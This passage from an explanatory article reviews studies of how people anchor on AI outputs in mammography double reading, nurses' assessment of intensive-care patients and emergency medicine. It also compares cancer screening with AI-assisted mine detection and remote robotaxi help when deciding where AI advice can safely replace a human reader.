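| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Human | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The second readers made far more corrections to the AI's first readings than to people's, but not enough to make up for the AI being less accurate at first. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, because the researchers had set its threshold to match the human readers' sensitivity. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had read first. Telling people where an answer came from takes no time, so it is an easy improvement to try.

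Second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed tumours. They removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that a first reader had missed. Anchoring could explain this, since an unmarked image gives a second reader no reason to look again, but these tumours may also have been harder to see. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no group of second readers who worked without seeing the first reader's marks.

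The AI can also sway people who judge first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Some changed their grade because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. But the first answer is still on record, so a hospital can count how often people changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

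### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Anchoring also matters in tasks that don't involve images. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. Each assessed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both.

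*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate. They did 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100 percent is possible because the measure is how much more concern people show for emergencies than for other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100 percent decline closes it, and a 120 percent decline makes nurses slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

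If we take the midpoint of each range, the AI would raise the average result as long as its predictions were badly misleading in fewer than about 36 percent of cases and highly accurate in the rest. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore approve a tool that sometimes leaves nurses unable to recognise an emergency. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each group separately.

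Unlike the short reasons in the convoy experiments, the notes rarely helped people reject bad advice, even when the notes contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The nurses had data they could have used, since people without AI handled some of the misleading cases easily. Hiding the bar until the nurses had rated the patient might have preserved their ability to judge such cases, but the study didn't test this.

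### A scan can wait

A radiologist can spend 30 seconds judging a scan before seeing the AI's answer without delaying anyone. A car at 30 m/s travels 900 metres in that time, so a driver can't form an independent opinion before an emergency takeover. Emergency medicine falls in between. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers made more accurate decisions about life-saving treatment with AI information and recommendations than without AI. But they often decided while information was still coming in. Waiting for more data gives an AI system more to base its advice on, but the advice may then come after the decision.

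The medical results apply better to vehicles that have stopped, such as a robotaxi that has called for help. A remote helper could describe what the camera shows before seeing the car's proposed plan, but this step might add a long delay. If a lone helper is busy half the time with 30-second calls, adding ten seconds to each call would double the average time to an answer, from 60 seconds to 120.

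Cancer screening and mine detection also differ in which errors come to light first. Tests show within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, but missed cancers may take years to appear. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and finished following them up by December 2025. Vehicle operators discover a missed mine as soon as they drive over it, but never learn whether a road they avoided was safe. They can therefore find out quickly that they trust "clear" labels too much, but may trust "not clear" labels for years without knowing how many detours were unnecessary.

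The biggest difference is how rare the danger is. In PRAIM, about six women in 1,000 had cancer, and radiologists found cancer in about one in 7,700 of the scans that the AI tagged as normal. In the simulated minefield, a quarter of the roads held mines, and about one in eight roads that the AI labelled "clear" was mined. Removing a reader from the cases the AI calls normal saves much work for little added risk in cancer screening, but in the minefield it would regularly send vehicles over mines.
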